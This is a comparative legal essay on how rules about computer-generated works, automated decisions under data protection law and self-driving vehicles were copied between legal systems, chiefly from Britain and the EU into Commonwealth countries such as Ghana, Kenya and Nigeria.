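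British law has a looser idea of authorship. It protects recordings and broadcasts under copyright itself and calls their producers authors, even though nobody needs to have been creative. A recording of birdsong has copyright in much the same way as a recording of music. It was therefore a small step to treat the organiser of a computer's output as its author.

Ukraine, a civil law country, has reached a similar result in its own way. Since 2023 its copyright law has given a 25-year related right in output that a computer program generates without human creativity. China has no special clause for such output, but some of its courts have protected AI images by finding a human author. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the court ruled for a man whose AI image someone else had posted online, reasoning that he had determined details of the image through his prompts.

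The continental view also entered British and Irish law through the EU. English courts used to ask whether a work had taken enough "skill, labour and judgment". From 2009 the EU's Court of Justice required every member state to ask whether a work was the "author's own intellectual creation", which it later described as a matter of free choices and a personal touch. Britain kept that test after leaving the EU. British law now combines a clause for works with no human author with a European test that presupposes one, much as English contract law took in the European duty of good faith.

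### One case and a contradiction

English courts have had few chances to address the conflict. By 2021, Goold could find only one case that interpreted section 9(3), *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a dispute between makers of coin-operated pool video games. In 2006 the High Court had to decide who had authored the images that appeared on screen during play. It chose the game's designer, who had devised the graphics and written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill or labour.

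Goold argues that the clause is either useless or unjustified. If a computer-generated work must be original, the clause is useless, because a human who supplies the originality is an ordinary author and doesn't need it, and a work with no such human has no copyright. If the clause is an exception to the originality test, it is unjustified, because it protects works that cost almost nothing to make, and there is no sign that the market would produce too few of them without copyright. He thinks the contradiction was there from the start, under the old English test as well as the European one, and the 1986 policy paper supports him.

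The UK government accepts that there is a contradiction, but doubts that a court would decide the clause never applies, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. The government cannot say what an original work by a machine would look like. Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) also finds it far from clear that the clause suits today's generative models.

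India has now answered the question. On 31 August 2026, the Registrar of Copyrights refused Thaler's application to register the same picture, which again named DABUS as the author and Thaler as the owner. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) explains that the order treats originality and authorship as separate questions. The Registrar found the picture original because it showed a minimum of creativity and did not copy an identified earlier work. Section 2(d)(vi), on who "causes" the work, governs authorship.

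On that second question the Registrar chose Thaler, who had designed the system, decided how to train it and supplied its inputs. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, quotes the order as recognising "the mastermind behind the creation of the work". The Registrar refused registration because Thaler would not unconditionally replace DABUS with himself on the form. So Thaler could apparently have obtained copyright in India for a work that no one can copyright under American law.

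This removes the contradiction by defining originality without reference to a human creator. Goold had considered a similar approach and rejected it, because "not copied" is the separate, lower standard that British law uses for recordings. The Indian order adds a requirement of minimal creativity, but leaves open how a process with no human creator can meet it. It also doesn't settle who owns the output of a commercial chatbot, since Thaler both built and ran his system, while a chatbot is built by a company and run by its customers.

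The order may not last, because the Delhi High Court took up Thaler's appeal on 26 November 2026 and will return to it in March 2027 (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*). One of Thaler's lawyers, Ankit Sahni, has dealt with the clause before. Mishra (2026) recounts in *Who owns the machine's imagination?* that the Copyright Office once registered Sahni's AI tool, RAGHAV, as his co-author on an artwork, then withdrew the tool's status.

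### Keeping or repealing the clause

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) describes a British consultation that asked whether the protection strikes the right balance. Britain, which wrote the rule, decided in 2022 to leave the law alone. In March 2026 the UK government changed course, proposing to keep monitoring the clause but to remove it unless evidence of its value emerges. Works that a person makes with AI assistance would keep their copyright, as would AI-generated sound recordings and films.

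The British government's reasons for favouring removal of the clause are that AI has made such works cheap, that almost nobody seems to rely on the clause, and that the United States and China attract more AI investment without a similar one. In its consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered the relevant question opposed keeping the current protection. Creative workers and firms dominated that group, and fewer than half of all respondents answered these questions. Of the third who said how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected some harm, often from legal confusion. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in its models' output.

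Software is the strongest reason to hesitate over repeal. Code counts as a literary work, and companies license and value software on the assumption that someone owns it. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code. If that code has no copyright, large parts of a very profitable industry are in the public domain. He suggests existing law may already be able to deal with this. The effect of repeal depends on how much a programmer must contribute before code counts as AI-assisted, which the government's proposal does not specify.

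Britain has not yet acted on the proposal. In a letter of 13 October 2026, the chair of the House of Commons culture committee complained that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and asked which minister was responsible.

The countries that copied Britain's rule have not followed its lead so far. Hong Kong reviewed its clause in 2024 and proposed to keep it. New Zealand still has its version, and Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* advises that the clause could cover works made with generative AI. India's government promised a second working paper on AI and copyright by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

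Ireland is under the most legal pressure. It took its clause from Britain, but it is still bound by the EU's originality test, and courts in the EU decide what "original" means. Irish Legal News' *Ireland at odds with EU on copyright and AI* reports on a Munich court's ruling that human creative influence must be identifiable in the finished work. The Irish lawyer Barry Scannell commented that Ireland's clause, which no court has tested, fits poorly with that standard.

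## Data protection laws and the right to contest automated decisions

The copyright clause on computer-made works spread from Britain only to places it had once ruled, but a French rule on automated decisions spread much further. In 1978 the French parliament limited decisions about people made by machines alone, such as automatic loan refusals. Lawmakers elsewhere have since included a limit on such decisions, or a right to contest them, in their data protection laws, which govern what organisations may do with information about people. Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, all common law members of the Commonwealth, have a version of this automated decision rule. The wording of their statutes helps to show how a French idea reached them.

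### How fast the laws spread

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 countries with one by March 2025, an average of 3.3 new countries a year. His earlier tallies show 8 new countries in the 1970s, 13 in the 1980s, 21 in the 1990s, 35 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s, though he has since revised some of the older figures slightly. The average since 2020 is 5.4 a year, a little slower than in the 2010s, probably because fewer countries are left without a law.

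Greenleaf (2025) reports in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that twelve countries joined the list of those with data protection laws in 2023 and 2024, and concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws. Simpson, who works for a professional association of privacy specialists, gives a newer count in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*: 179 of 240 jurisdictions, home to about 80% of the world's people, have such laws. Because Simpson counts jurisdictions rather than countries, comparing this total with Greenleaf's does not show how many countries joined in between. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a data protection law. The University of Passau's tracker listed only 143 countries in early 2024.

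Many countries in every legal family have adopted data protection laws, so the existence of a law reveals little about legal tradition. The dates of adoption are more informative, at least in Africa. Tunisia and Burkina Faso legislated in 2004, Senegal in 2008, and Morocco and Benin in 2009. Ghana followed in 2012, South Africa in 2013, Kenya and Uganda in 2019, and Nigeria in 2023. Mauritius, a Commonwealth member, also legislated in 2004, but it has a mixed legal system with a French-style civil code.

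### Adequacy, treaties and networks of regulators

French-speaking Africa may have moved first because of its legal tradition, but several other forces pushed countries towards European rules. The most obvious is the adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, a French company that wants a call centre in Accra to handle its customer records needs special contract terms or some other legal ground. The EU created this system in a 1995 directive, a law that member states had to write into their own statutes, and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018.

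Some governments wrote privacy laws to get or keep an EU adequacy decision. According to *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws* (Sonnenberg, 2024), Switzerland overhauled a lax law in 2023 to keep its decision. Japan set up an independent regulator partly to meet the EU's criteria (Zhang, 2025, *The EU's Digital Footprint*) and obtained its decision in 2019. This pressure crosses legal families, since Argentina and Uruguay have decisions, as do New Zealand and, for commercial firms, Canada.

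Adequacy explains less in Africa, where no country had an adequacy decision by early 2025, though some governments may have hoped for one. It also cannot explain why a country adopts the automated decision rule in particular, because New Zealand and Japan both received adequacy decisions without a general rule of that kind.

Countries also adopt data protection rules by joining treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on data protection, Convention 108, in 1981. Eight countries outside Europe have joined: Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay. Seven have civil law and Mauritius has a mixed system, so no common law country outside Europe is a member. That looks like an effect of legal family, but all eight also have close language ties to France, Spain or Portugal.

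Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, found that non-EU members of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, differed in how their laws treated automated decisions. Mexico and Tunisia had no rule on them. Argentina, Morocco and Senegal followed the French model, Albania and Armenia stayed close to the EU directive, and Mauritius had updated its law to match the GDPR. The treaty itself did not mention automated decisions until its members revised it in 2018.

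In 2010, the West African regional bloc ECOWAS adopted an act that obliges its members, including Ghana and Senegal, to pass data protection laws. Senegal had already passed one modeled on French law in 2008, and Ghana passed one modeled on British law in 2012. The regional act may have led Ghana to legislate sooner, but Ghana evidently did not take the wording of its law from the act.

Regulators also learn from one another through networks. The Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking network dates from 2003, the French-speaking one from 2007, and the Commonwealth's Common Thread Network from 2014. Members of each older network share a language and mostly a legal family, so the networks are not evidence of which tie matters more. They do fit the African dates, because in 2008 a French-speaking government could ask an organised group of regulators who shared its language for advice, and an English-speaking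 one could not.

### Measuring the resemblance

Few researchers have tried to measure how much data protection laws resemble each other. Sonnenberg compared eight jurisdictions under 24 headings. Sixteen headings concern duties that bind an organisation whatever the individual does, such as data security, and eight concern the individual's own powers, such as consent and access. He ranked the jurisdictions under each heading, combined the rankings, and then made an overall judgment that took account of enforcement.

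| Jurisdiction | Main legal tradition | Strictness on paper | After counting enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Civil law | High | High |
| Brazil | Civil law | High | Low |
| China | Civil law influence, socialist | High | Separate group |
| California | Common law | Medium | High |
| Ghana | Common law | Medium | Low |
| Switzerland | Civil law | Medium | Medium |
| Japan | Civil law | Low | Medium |
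| United States | Common law | Low | Medium |

Legal family is a poor guide to how these jurisdictions regulate personal data. Sonnenberg groups Ghana's basic approach with Germany's and Brazil's, because all three allow organisations to handle personal data only on listed grounds. He finds Japan closer to the United States, because both mostly let organisations collect data and regulate what happens afterwards. His ranking is at most suggestive, because he compiled it alone, for only eight jurisdictions, to supply data for a study of why people disclose information.

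Zhang tracked 28 types of provision in Japan and Singapore over three decades and recorded when each country first adopted an element of European law. Japan adopted 3 elements by 2005, 12 more by 2016 and 2 more by 2022. Singapore adopted 4 in a voluntary code of 2002, 3 in its 2012 statute and 2 by 2022. Zhang attributes Japan's convergence mainly to long contact with European officials, for instance in drafting the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She finds that competition mattered most in Singapore. Hong Kong had passed a privacy law in 1996, and an official committee warned in 2002 that Singapore's earlier code ignored the EU's limits on data transfers.

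The Singapore score probably overstates European influence on the text, because counting shared ideas alone doesn't show where the wording came from. Two of the four elements that Zhang counts in the 2002 code are its principles on "identifying purposes" and "limiting collection", in clauses 4.2 and 4.4. A code that the Canadian Standards Association published in 1996 has principles with the same names and clause numbers, and Canada's parliament attached that code to its privacy law in 2000. The ideas are European as well as Canadian, but Singapore's drafters took the words from Canada, another common law country in the Commonwealth.

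Zhang also summarises a 2024 study by Corning of privacy laws in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Corning argues that explanations based on the Brussels effect leave out local conditions. Fast digitalisation had created domestic demand for regulation, and the GDPR was available as a template. One of the four countries has a mixed legal system, one has common law and two have civil law, which suggests that a ready template can matter more than legal family.

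Carrillo and Jackson (2022) found in *Follow the Leader?* that 12 of 20 Latin American countries had at least debated data protection changes in the five years after the EU adopted the GDPR. The governments that legislated left out some of the GDPR's main innovations and preferred general rules, leaving regulators to settle the details later.

### Commonwealth countries that took only part

The larger common law members of the Commonwealth were slower to accept European-style rules, and several still leave out the rule on automated decisions. India passed its first general data protection statute in 2023 and issued the rules to bring it into force only in late 2025. Indian firms must keep data accurate when they use it to make a decision about someone, but people have no right to contest a decision on the grounds that a machine made it. New Zealand rewrote its privacy law in 2020 without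 adding such a right. Australia decided in 2024 that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computers.

Canada offers the best comparison because it has two legal traditions. The federal private-sector law of 2000 has no rule on automated decisions, and a bill that would have given people an explanation of such decisions died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Quebec, the only province with a civil code, passed its own rule in 2021, which has applied to businesses since September 2023. Legal tradition could explain this difference, but so could language, since Quebec's regulator belongs to the network of French-speaking regulators and helped found it in Montreal. Quebec's politicians also often legislate separately from Ottawa for reasons unrelated to legal tradition or language.

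The Commonwealth as an organisation did little to spread the rule. Its Secretariat has published model provisions on data protection, but most of these statutes predate them.

### From a French ban to a European right

The French rule grew out of an outcry in 1974, when a newspaper reported on SAFARI, a government project to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The resulting bill of 1976 covered only courts and public authorities, and barred them from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing.

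In the 1978 law, Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts. According to Djeffal, a 1977 Senate report mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States, acknowledged that human judges make mistakes too, and raised the concern that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility. Under the law, a court could not base a decision on an automated profile, even together with other evidence. Other bodies could use a profile as long as it was not their only basis. Few systems made such decisions at the time, so the legislators were mostly guarding against future ones.

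When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it almost translated the French sentence on administrative and private decisions.

| French law of 1978 | Commission proposal of 1990 |
|---|---|
| "décision administrative ou privée" | "administrative or private decision" |
| "appréciation sur un comportement humain" | "assessment of his conduct" |
| "pour seul fondement" | "as its sole basis" |
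| "définition du profil ou de la personnalité" | "defining his profile or personality" |

The Commission left out the rule on courts and turned the ban into a right "not to be subject to" an automated decision. It feared that people would lose influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow", and that officials would trust a machine's apparently objective answer too much. The European Parliament then added exceptions, including one for consent, which the Commission rejected. Governments argued over whether to have a rule at all.

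Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was a compromise. It gave everyone the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if those decisions were based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Member states had to allow such decisions in connection with a contract if the person's request was granted or they could give their view. Member states could also authorise other such decisions by law, with safeguards.

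Fifteen countries, including Britain and Ireland, had to write this rule into their own law. It entered the common law world because EU membership required it.

### The British version

Britain implemented the rule through a system of notices and deadlines. Under section 12 of the *Data Protection Act 1998*, an individual could write to an organisation and require it not to take significant decisions about them solely by automatic means. If the individual had sent no such notice, the organisation could take the decision automatically, but it had to tell them so as soon as reasonably practicable. The individual then had 21 days to require the organisation to reconsider the decision or make a new one by other means, and the organisation had another 21 days to reply with the steps it would take. A court could order it to comply.

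The directive's four examples remained in the same order, from performance at work to conduct, but the phrase about legal effects was dropped. The exceptions for contracts and for decisions under a statute became a separate category of "exempt decisions", which had to meet one condition from each of two lists. This is typical common law drafting, with notices, deadlines and definitions where the French law stated the principle in one sentence. It also changed the protection, because a person who sent no notice could not prevent an automated decision.

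Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, including profiling, that has legal or similarly significant effects. It does not adopt the British procedure. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Djeffal reports that scholars disagreed over whether the article bans such decisions or only gives people a right they must invoke. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided that it is a ban.

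Because the GDPR applied directly in Britain, section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* dealt only with the exception for decisions that a law authorises, where the GDPR leaves safeguards to each country. Section 14 reused the 1998 Act's procedure of written notification, but gave people one month instead of 21 days to ask the organisation to reconsider. Section 96, which covers the intelligence services, also reused the 1998 Act's wording on contracts.

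A foreign drafter could copy a complete rule on automated decisions from Britain's 1998 Data Protection Act. The 2018 Act sets out the safeguards for a special case, so a drafter copying it would also have to take the basic right from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### The rule in Africa, Brazil and Quebec

| Law | What the person can do | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal 2008, Morocco 2009 | Rely on a ban, which is strictest for courts | France, as amended in 2004 |
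| Ghana 2012 | Object in advance by written notice, or ask for reconsideration | Britain 1998 |
| South Africa 2013 | Rely on a ban with exceptions for contracts and laws | EU directive, apparently through Dutch law |
| Brazil 2018 | Ask for a review, which a machine may carry out | Mainly Brazilian |
| Kenya 2019 | Rely on a right not to be subject, and ask for reconsideration | GDPR and Britain 2018 |
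| Uganda 2019 | Ask for reconsideration within 21 days | Britain 1998 |
| Quebec 2021 | Receive notice and reasons, and put their view to an employee | Mainly Quebec's own |
| Nigeria 2023 | Rely on a right not to be subject, with three exceptions | GDPR |

Senegal and Morocco are examples of copying within the civil law family. Their laws match, almost word for word, the version that France adopted in 2004 when it adjusted its law to the EU directive. Djeffal treats them as following the original French ban of 1978, but the texts he reprints contain an exception for contracts, which the 1978 law did not have. Both countries' laws also keep the separate, stricter French sentence on court decisions. The directive has no such sentence, so the drafters must have worked from French law or from a text based on it.

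Uruguay did much the same with Spanish law. Djeffal singles out Uruguay's 2008 statute because it requires organisations to reveal their valuation criteria, but Spain's 1999 data protection law already contained that duty in nearly the same words. Uruguay's drafters left the word for "solely" out of the opening paragraph, so read literally, that paragraph also covers decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. The next paragraph still has the restriction, so the omission may well be a copying mistake.

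The British source is just as clear in Ghana's law. Section 41 of GhaLII's *Data Protection Act, 2012* (2012) has exactly the same title as the British section 12, "Rights in relation to automated decision-taking". An individual is "entitled at any time by notice in writing" to require that no significant decision rest solely on automatic processing, and the section has the same two 21-day periods as the British one.

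Ghana's drafters dropped the British rule's list of examples and its requirement that the processing evaluate the person, so the Ghanaian rule covers more kinds of processing. They also dropped the condition that an organisation safeguard the person's interests before relying on the contract exception. The section therefore does not cover a Ghanaian bank that lets a program refuse a loan application, although lending is the most obvious use for the rule. Complaints go to the Data Protection Commission instead of a court.

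The next section of Ghana's Act, section 42, is even better evidence of copying. It creates rights over "exempt manual data", the British Act's term for old paper files that were temporarily free from some of its rules. The British provision on these files expired in October 2007. Ghana passed its Act in 2012 and had no such transition to manage. Drafters working from the directive, which never used the term, would have had no reason to write this section.

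The immediate source for these sections of the Ghanaian Act was British. Sonnenberg attributes the Act to the EU directive and partly to American influence, which fairly describes the origin of its ideas.

Uganda's parliament passed its law in 2019, after Britain had repealed the 1998 Act, but the bill dated from 2015. ULII, Uganda's online law library, lists section 27 under the same British title. The compliance service DataGuidance describes the whole statute as mirroring the 1998 Act, and CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda* confirms the 21 days. Other headings suggest different sources. One section covers data handled by an "operator", South Africa's term for a company that processes data on another's behalf. Uganda's drafters seem to have used several African and British texts.

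Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* combines EU and British law. Its first two subsections are article 22 of the GDPR with small changes, such as "consent" in place of "explicit consent". The next two follow section 14 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 almost word for word, including the instruction to consider "any information provided by the data subject that is relevant to it". The last subsection gives a Kenyan minister the power that the British section gave to the Secretary of State.

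Kenya's law combines the GDPR and British provisions poorly. The British Section 14 covered only decisions that a law authorises, because the GDPR protected people in the other cases. Kenya's drafters left out the GDPR's safeguards for those cases, including the right to human intervention, and applied the British procedure to every significant automated decision. They also replaced the one-month deadline for requesting reconsideration with "after a reasonable period", which, read literally, makes a person wait before asking.

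Nigeria's lawmakers followed the EU's GDPR rather than British law. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, describes the Nigerian right in nearly the words of article 22, including the reference to profiling. Adeola Oyinlade's law firm guide, *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023 (NDPA) Restrictions On Automated Data Processing*, lists the same three exceptions as the GDPR: consent, contract and authorization by law. Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) is headed "Automated decision making", whereas British drafters wrote "decision-taking".

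Section 71 of South Africa's 2013 data protection statute bans decisions with legal consequences or a substantial effect if they rest solely on automated profiling. Its exceptions for contracts and for laws with safeguards come from the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Several of the statute's terms, including "responsible party" for the organisation in charge, also appear in the English translation of the Dutch data protection act of 2000. South Africa has a mixed legal system with private law that is partly Dutch in origin, and it seems to have used the Dutch act as its model rather than Britain's version of the same directive.

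Brazil and Quebec borrowed the European right to contest automated decisions and wrote their own texts. Brazil's 2018 law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests. A 2011 credit-reporting law had already given Brazilian borrowers a similar right. The 2018 text originally required a human reviewer, but the government removed that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore it. A second program can therefore review the first one's decision, which defeats much of the purpose of the European rule.

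Quebec allows decisions based exclusively on automated processing, and its rules apply however minor the decision's effects. A business that makes such a decision must say so when it tells the person the outcome. If asked, it must explain the reasons and the main factors, and it must let the person present "observations" to an employee who can review the decision. That wording more likely comes from Quebec's own law on administrative decisions than from the French, Senegalese or Moroccan texts, which also refer to presenting observations.

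The right to contest automated decisions, a civil law idea, reached Ghana and Uganda through British drafting, much as EU competition rules reached Singapore through Britain. Kenya got it partly through Britain, and Nigeria took it directly from the EU text. Timing explains much of the difference. Until 2018, common law drafters could find the whole rule in British legislation, but after that the British statute no longer contained the basic right. Drafters seem to have followed their legal family only while their usual source still contained what they needed.

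Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances. Organisations must inform the person and let them make representations, challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The changes to data protection law are all in force, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, a page by the ICO, the British regulator. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, notes that the changes remove the need for section 14, so Kenya still has wording that Britain no longer needs.

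Ghana is revising its data protection law, and its drafters have kept the British structure. The *Data Protection Bill, 2025* (2025) keeps the 1998 British title for its section on automated decisions and adds rights from the GDPR, such as erasure and moving one's data to another provider. The section on "exempt manual data" has become one on "manual data".

### After enactment

Ghana had a data protection law for more than a decade before its regulator made much use of it. Sonnenberg writes that the regulator was so inactive until it announced enforcement in late 2023 that an observer could have thought it did not exist. Few organisations registered as the law requires, though failing to register is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ghana relies on criminal prosecution and has no administrative fines, so enforcement depends on the regulator bringing cases to court.

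Weak enforcement also occurs outside Africa and under laws that were not copied. Switzerland, too, leaves punishment to criminal prosecutors. Its cantonal prosecutors lack expertise in data protection, and Sonnenberg finds enforcement weak there. In Brazil, he blames structural problems in the courts for the gap between a strict law and how it is applied. Even Germany, whose law he ranks with China's as the strictest on paper, does not fully enforce it.

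Kenya's government began issuing a digital identity card, the Huduma Card, without first assessing the risks to personal data. Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to roll it out because section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act required such an assessment, according to Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation. Kenya's drafters had taken that requirement from the GDPR, and the court enforced it within two years of the law's enactment.

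Nigerian judges have tied the 2023 Act to the country's constitution. Mondaq's *A data privacy breach is now enforceable as a constitutional right* explains how the Lagos High Court did this in a customer's case against Guaranty Trust Bank. The court relied on a 2021 appeal decision that had placed data protection within the constitutional right to privacy, and held that rights under the Act therefore fall within it too. This is ordinary common law reasoning from precedent, applied to a statute full of EU wording. The regulator has also pursued large firms, fining Meta $32.8 million in February 2025.

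Uganda enforces its data protection laws unevenly, according to APC, an international network of civil society groups. Its *Uneven Enforcement of Data Protection Laws Puts Data Subjects' Rights at Risk* (2026) examines the country's 2026 elections, for which the authorities used biometric systems to verify voters.

None of these cases was decided under the automated decision rule. The rule's effect on lenders and public agencies in the countries that copied it remains largely untested, and a regulator that struggles to register organisations is unlikely to examine their algorithms.

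Local additions can make a copied law more burdensome than the original. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult the regulator only if its assessment still shows a high risk. Kenya's Act has the same duty but also requires organisations to submit their assessment reports sixty days before processing begins, which could delay a small company's product launch by two months. Kenya's hybrid rule also requires an organisation to send a written notice after every significant, fully automated decision. A mobile lender that approves or refuses loans in seconds could have to send thousands of notices a day. Ghana's register carries fees and requires renewal every two years, and Sonnenberg notes that Switzerland abandoned the same instrument as inefficient.

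### Did Europe impose these laws?

Such costs have led to a charge of imperialism. Cara Mannion argued in *Data Imperialism*, a 2020 law review article, that the GDPR harms African online businesses by holding them to expensive standards that their governments had no part in writing. Bradford describes the Brussels effect as a unilateral power to regulate world markets. A government that wants an adequacy decision has to satisfy the EU's criteria, and the EU takes on no obligation in return.

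Carrillo and Jackson report that the law professor Paul Schwartz disputes this one-sided picture. He accepts that the EU bargains and uses market pressure, but adds that European data protection succeeded partly because its ideas were attractive and easy to transplant. The Latin American evidence partly supports him, since governments under compulsion would hardly have left out as many of the GDPR's main innovations as Carrillo and Jackson found.

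Kenya's case is stronger because the demand came from its own citizens. A government page, *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, says that the law follows the EU's example and that the government hurried the bill because opponents of the Huduma registration feared for the safety of their data. The law was also meant to put into effect the right to privacy in Kenya's 2010 constitution. Kenyans then used it against the government.

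Pressure from the EU probably mattered most in Switzerland and Japan, rich trading partners that wanted adequacy decisions and got them. It is a weaker explanation for Ghana, which copied a British Act, including its expired categories, and still had no adequacy decision thirteen years later.

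## Laws on self-driving vehicles

Governments that wanted to allow self-driving cars had no equivalent of the European text that drafters of data protection laws could copy, which lawmakers had already debated for years. Nevada passed the first statute in 2011, and for the next decade several countries worked on the problem at once. Some of them, especially Britain, published long consultation papers that show which foreign laws they read.

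Traffic law assumes a human driver, who must hold a licence, stay sober and stop at red lights. If software is driving, the police may have nobody to prosecute, and an injured pedestrian may have nobody to sue for careless driving. *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's National Transport Commission, warns that the person in the car could instead be unfairly held liable for a crash that happened while the system was in control.

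Lawmakers mostly describe the technology with a scale from 0 to 5 devised by SAE International, an engineering society. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without human help but may work only in certain places or weather, while a level 5 car has no such limits.

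### The two road treaties

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968 set common traffic rules so that people can drive abroad. Both require every vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times.

Membership of the Vienna and Geneva Conventions only roughly follows legal families. Most of continental Europe joined the Vienna Convention, including Germany, France and Switzerland, as did civil law countries elsewhere, such as Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire. The common law countries Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore kept to the Geneva Convention. But *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a British consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, lists Japan and Spain, which have civil law, as members of the Geneva Convention only, alongside Ireland and the United States. Kenya, Pakistan and Guyana have common law and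 belong to the Vienna Convention. Britain signed the Vienna Convention in 1968 but became its 76th full member only on 28 March 2019.

The driver rule was a bigger obstacle in some countries than in others, although the two treaties word it similarly. A ratified treaty is part of domestic law in France and Switzerland, but in Britain, as in most common law countries, it has no direct effect in court until Parliament legislates. The two British commissions found no British law that directly required a vehicle to have a driver. The closest was a 1986 regulation against leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running, and the commissions thought someone in a remote control centre could count as attending it. In the United States, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2012 that the Geneva Convention probably allowed automated driving as long as a human could intervene.

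The members of the Vienna Convention changed their treaty twice. One amendment, in force since March 2016, accepts automated systems that meet UN vehicle standards or that the driver can override or switch off, but it was still written for vehicles with a driver. A parallel amendment to the Geneva Convention failed to win enough support.

The second change, Article 34 bis, treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose rules apply to the vehicle. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed the text (United Nations, 2020). None of them has a common law system. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, a Dutch government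 treaty record. Amendments to the Vienna Convention bind every member that does not object in time, so this one also bound countries that had taken little part in the debate, such as Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Those countries would still have to pass national laws before they could use it.

### Who is the driver?

| Place | Main law | Human role while the system drives | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
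| Nevada | 2011, since revised | None required in a fully self-driving car | In force |
| Germany | Acts of 2017 and 2021 | A driver who may look away, or a remote technical supervisor | Both in force |
| Singapore | 2017 amendments | Set by the rules for each trial | In force, for trials |
| Britain | Acts of 2018 and 2024 | A "user-in-charge" who is not a driver, or a licensed operator | 2018 Act in force, 2024 Act only partly |
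| Japan | Amendments of 2019 and 2022 | A driver ready to take over, or a remote supervisor | In force |
| France | 2021 ordinance | A driver ready to take over, or a remote operator | In force since 2022 |
| Hong Kong | 2023 amendments | A backup operator | In force, for pilots |
| Switzerland | 2023 amendments | A driver on motorways, or a remote operator on approved routes | In force since 2025 |
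| Australia | Planned national law | A person ready to take over at level 3, undecided above that | Drafted but not public |

Nevada passed a short statute on self-driving vehicles in 2011 after lobbying by Google, which was testing self-driving cars. The statute defined an autonomous vehicle as one that drives itself using "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates", and required the state's motor vehicle department to write the detailed rules. Florida and California passed their own laws in 2012. These first laws treated the person who switched the system on as the vehicle's operator, even if they were not sitting in it. Some later state laws moved this responsibility to others. A 2017 Texas law, for example, makes the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

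California's rules of April 2018 let the public ride in cars without a safety driver, but left companies largely responsible for checking safety. A manufacturer's representative had to certify "under penalty of perjury", among other things, that the vehicle met federal standards and could not drive itself outside its stated conditions. Congress has not passed a national law on self-driving vehicles.

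Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017, fifteen months after the first Vienna amendment took effect. The person who switches on a level 3 system remains the driver. They may turn away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system signals them to, or when it should be obvious to them that the system can no longer handle the driving. The car must record whether the human or the system was in control, so that a driver cannot simply blame the system after a crash.

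The German act of 2021 allows driverless level 4 vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. A technical supervisor, a person who can work from a control centre, must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, the vehicle proposes the manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely by itself. The act came a year before Article 34 bis took effect, and having a human who could intervene made it easier to argue that the act complied with the Vienna Convention.

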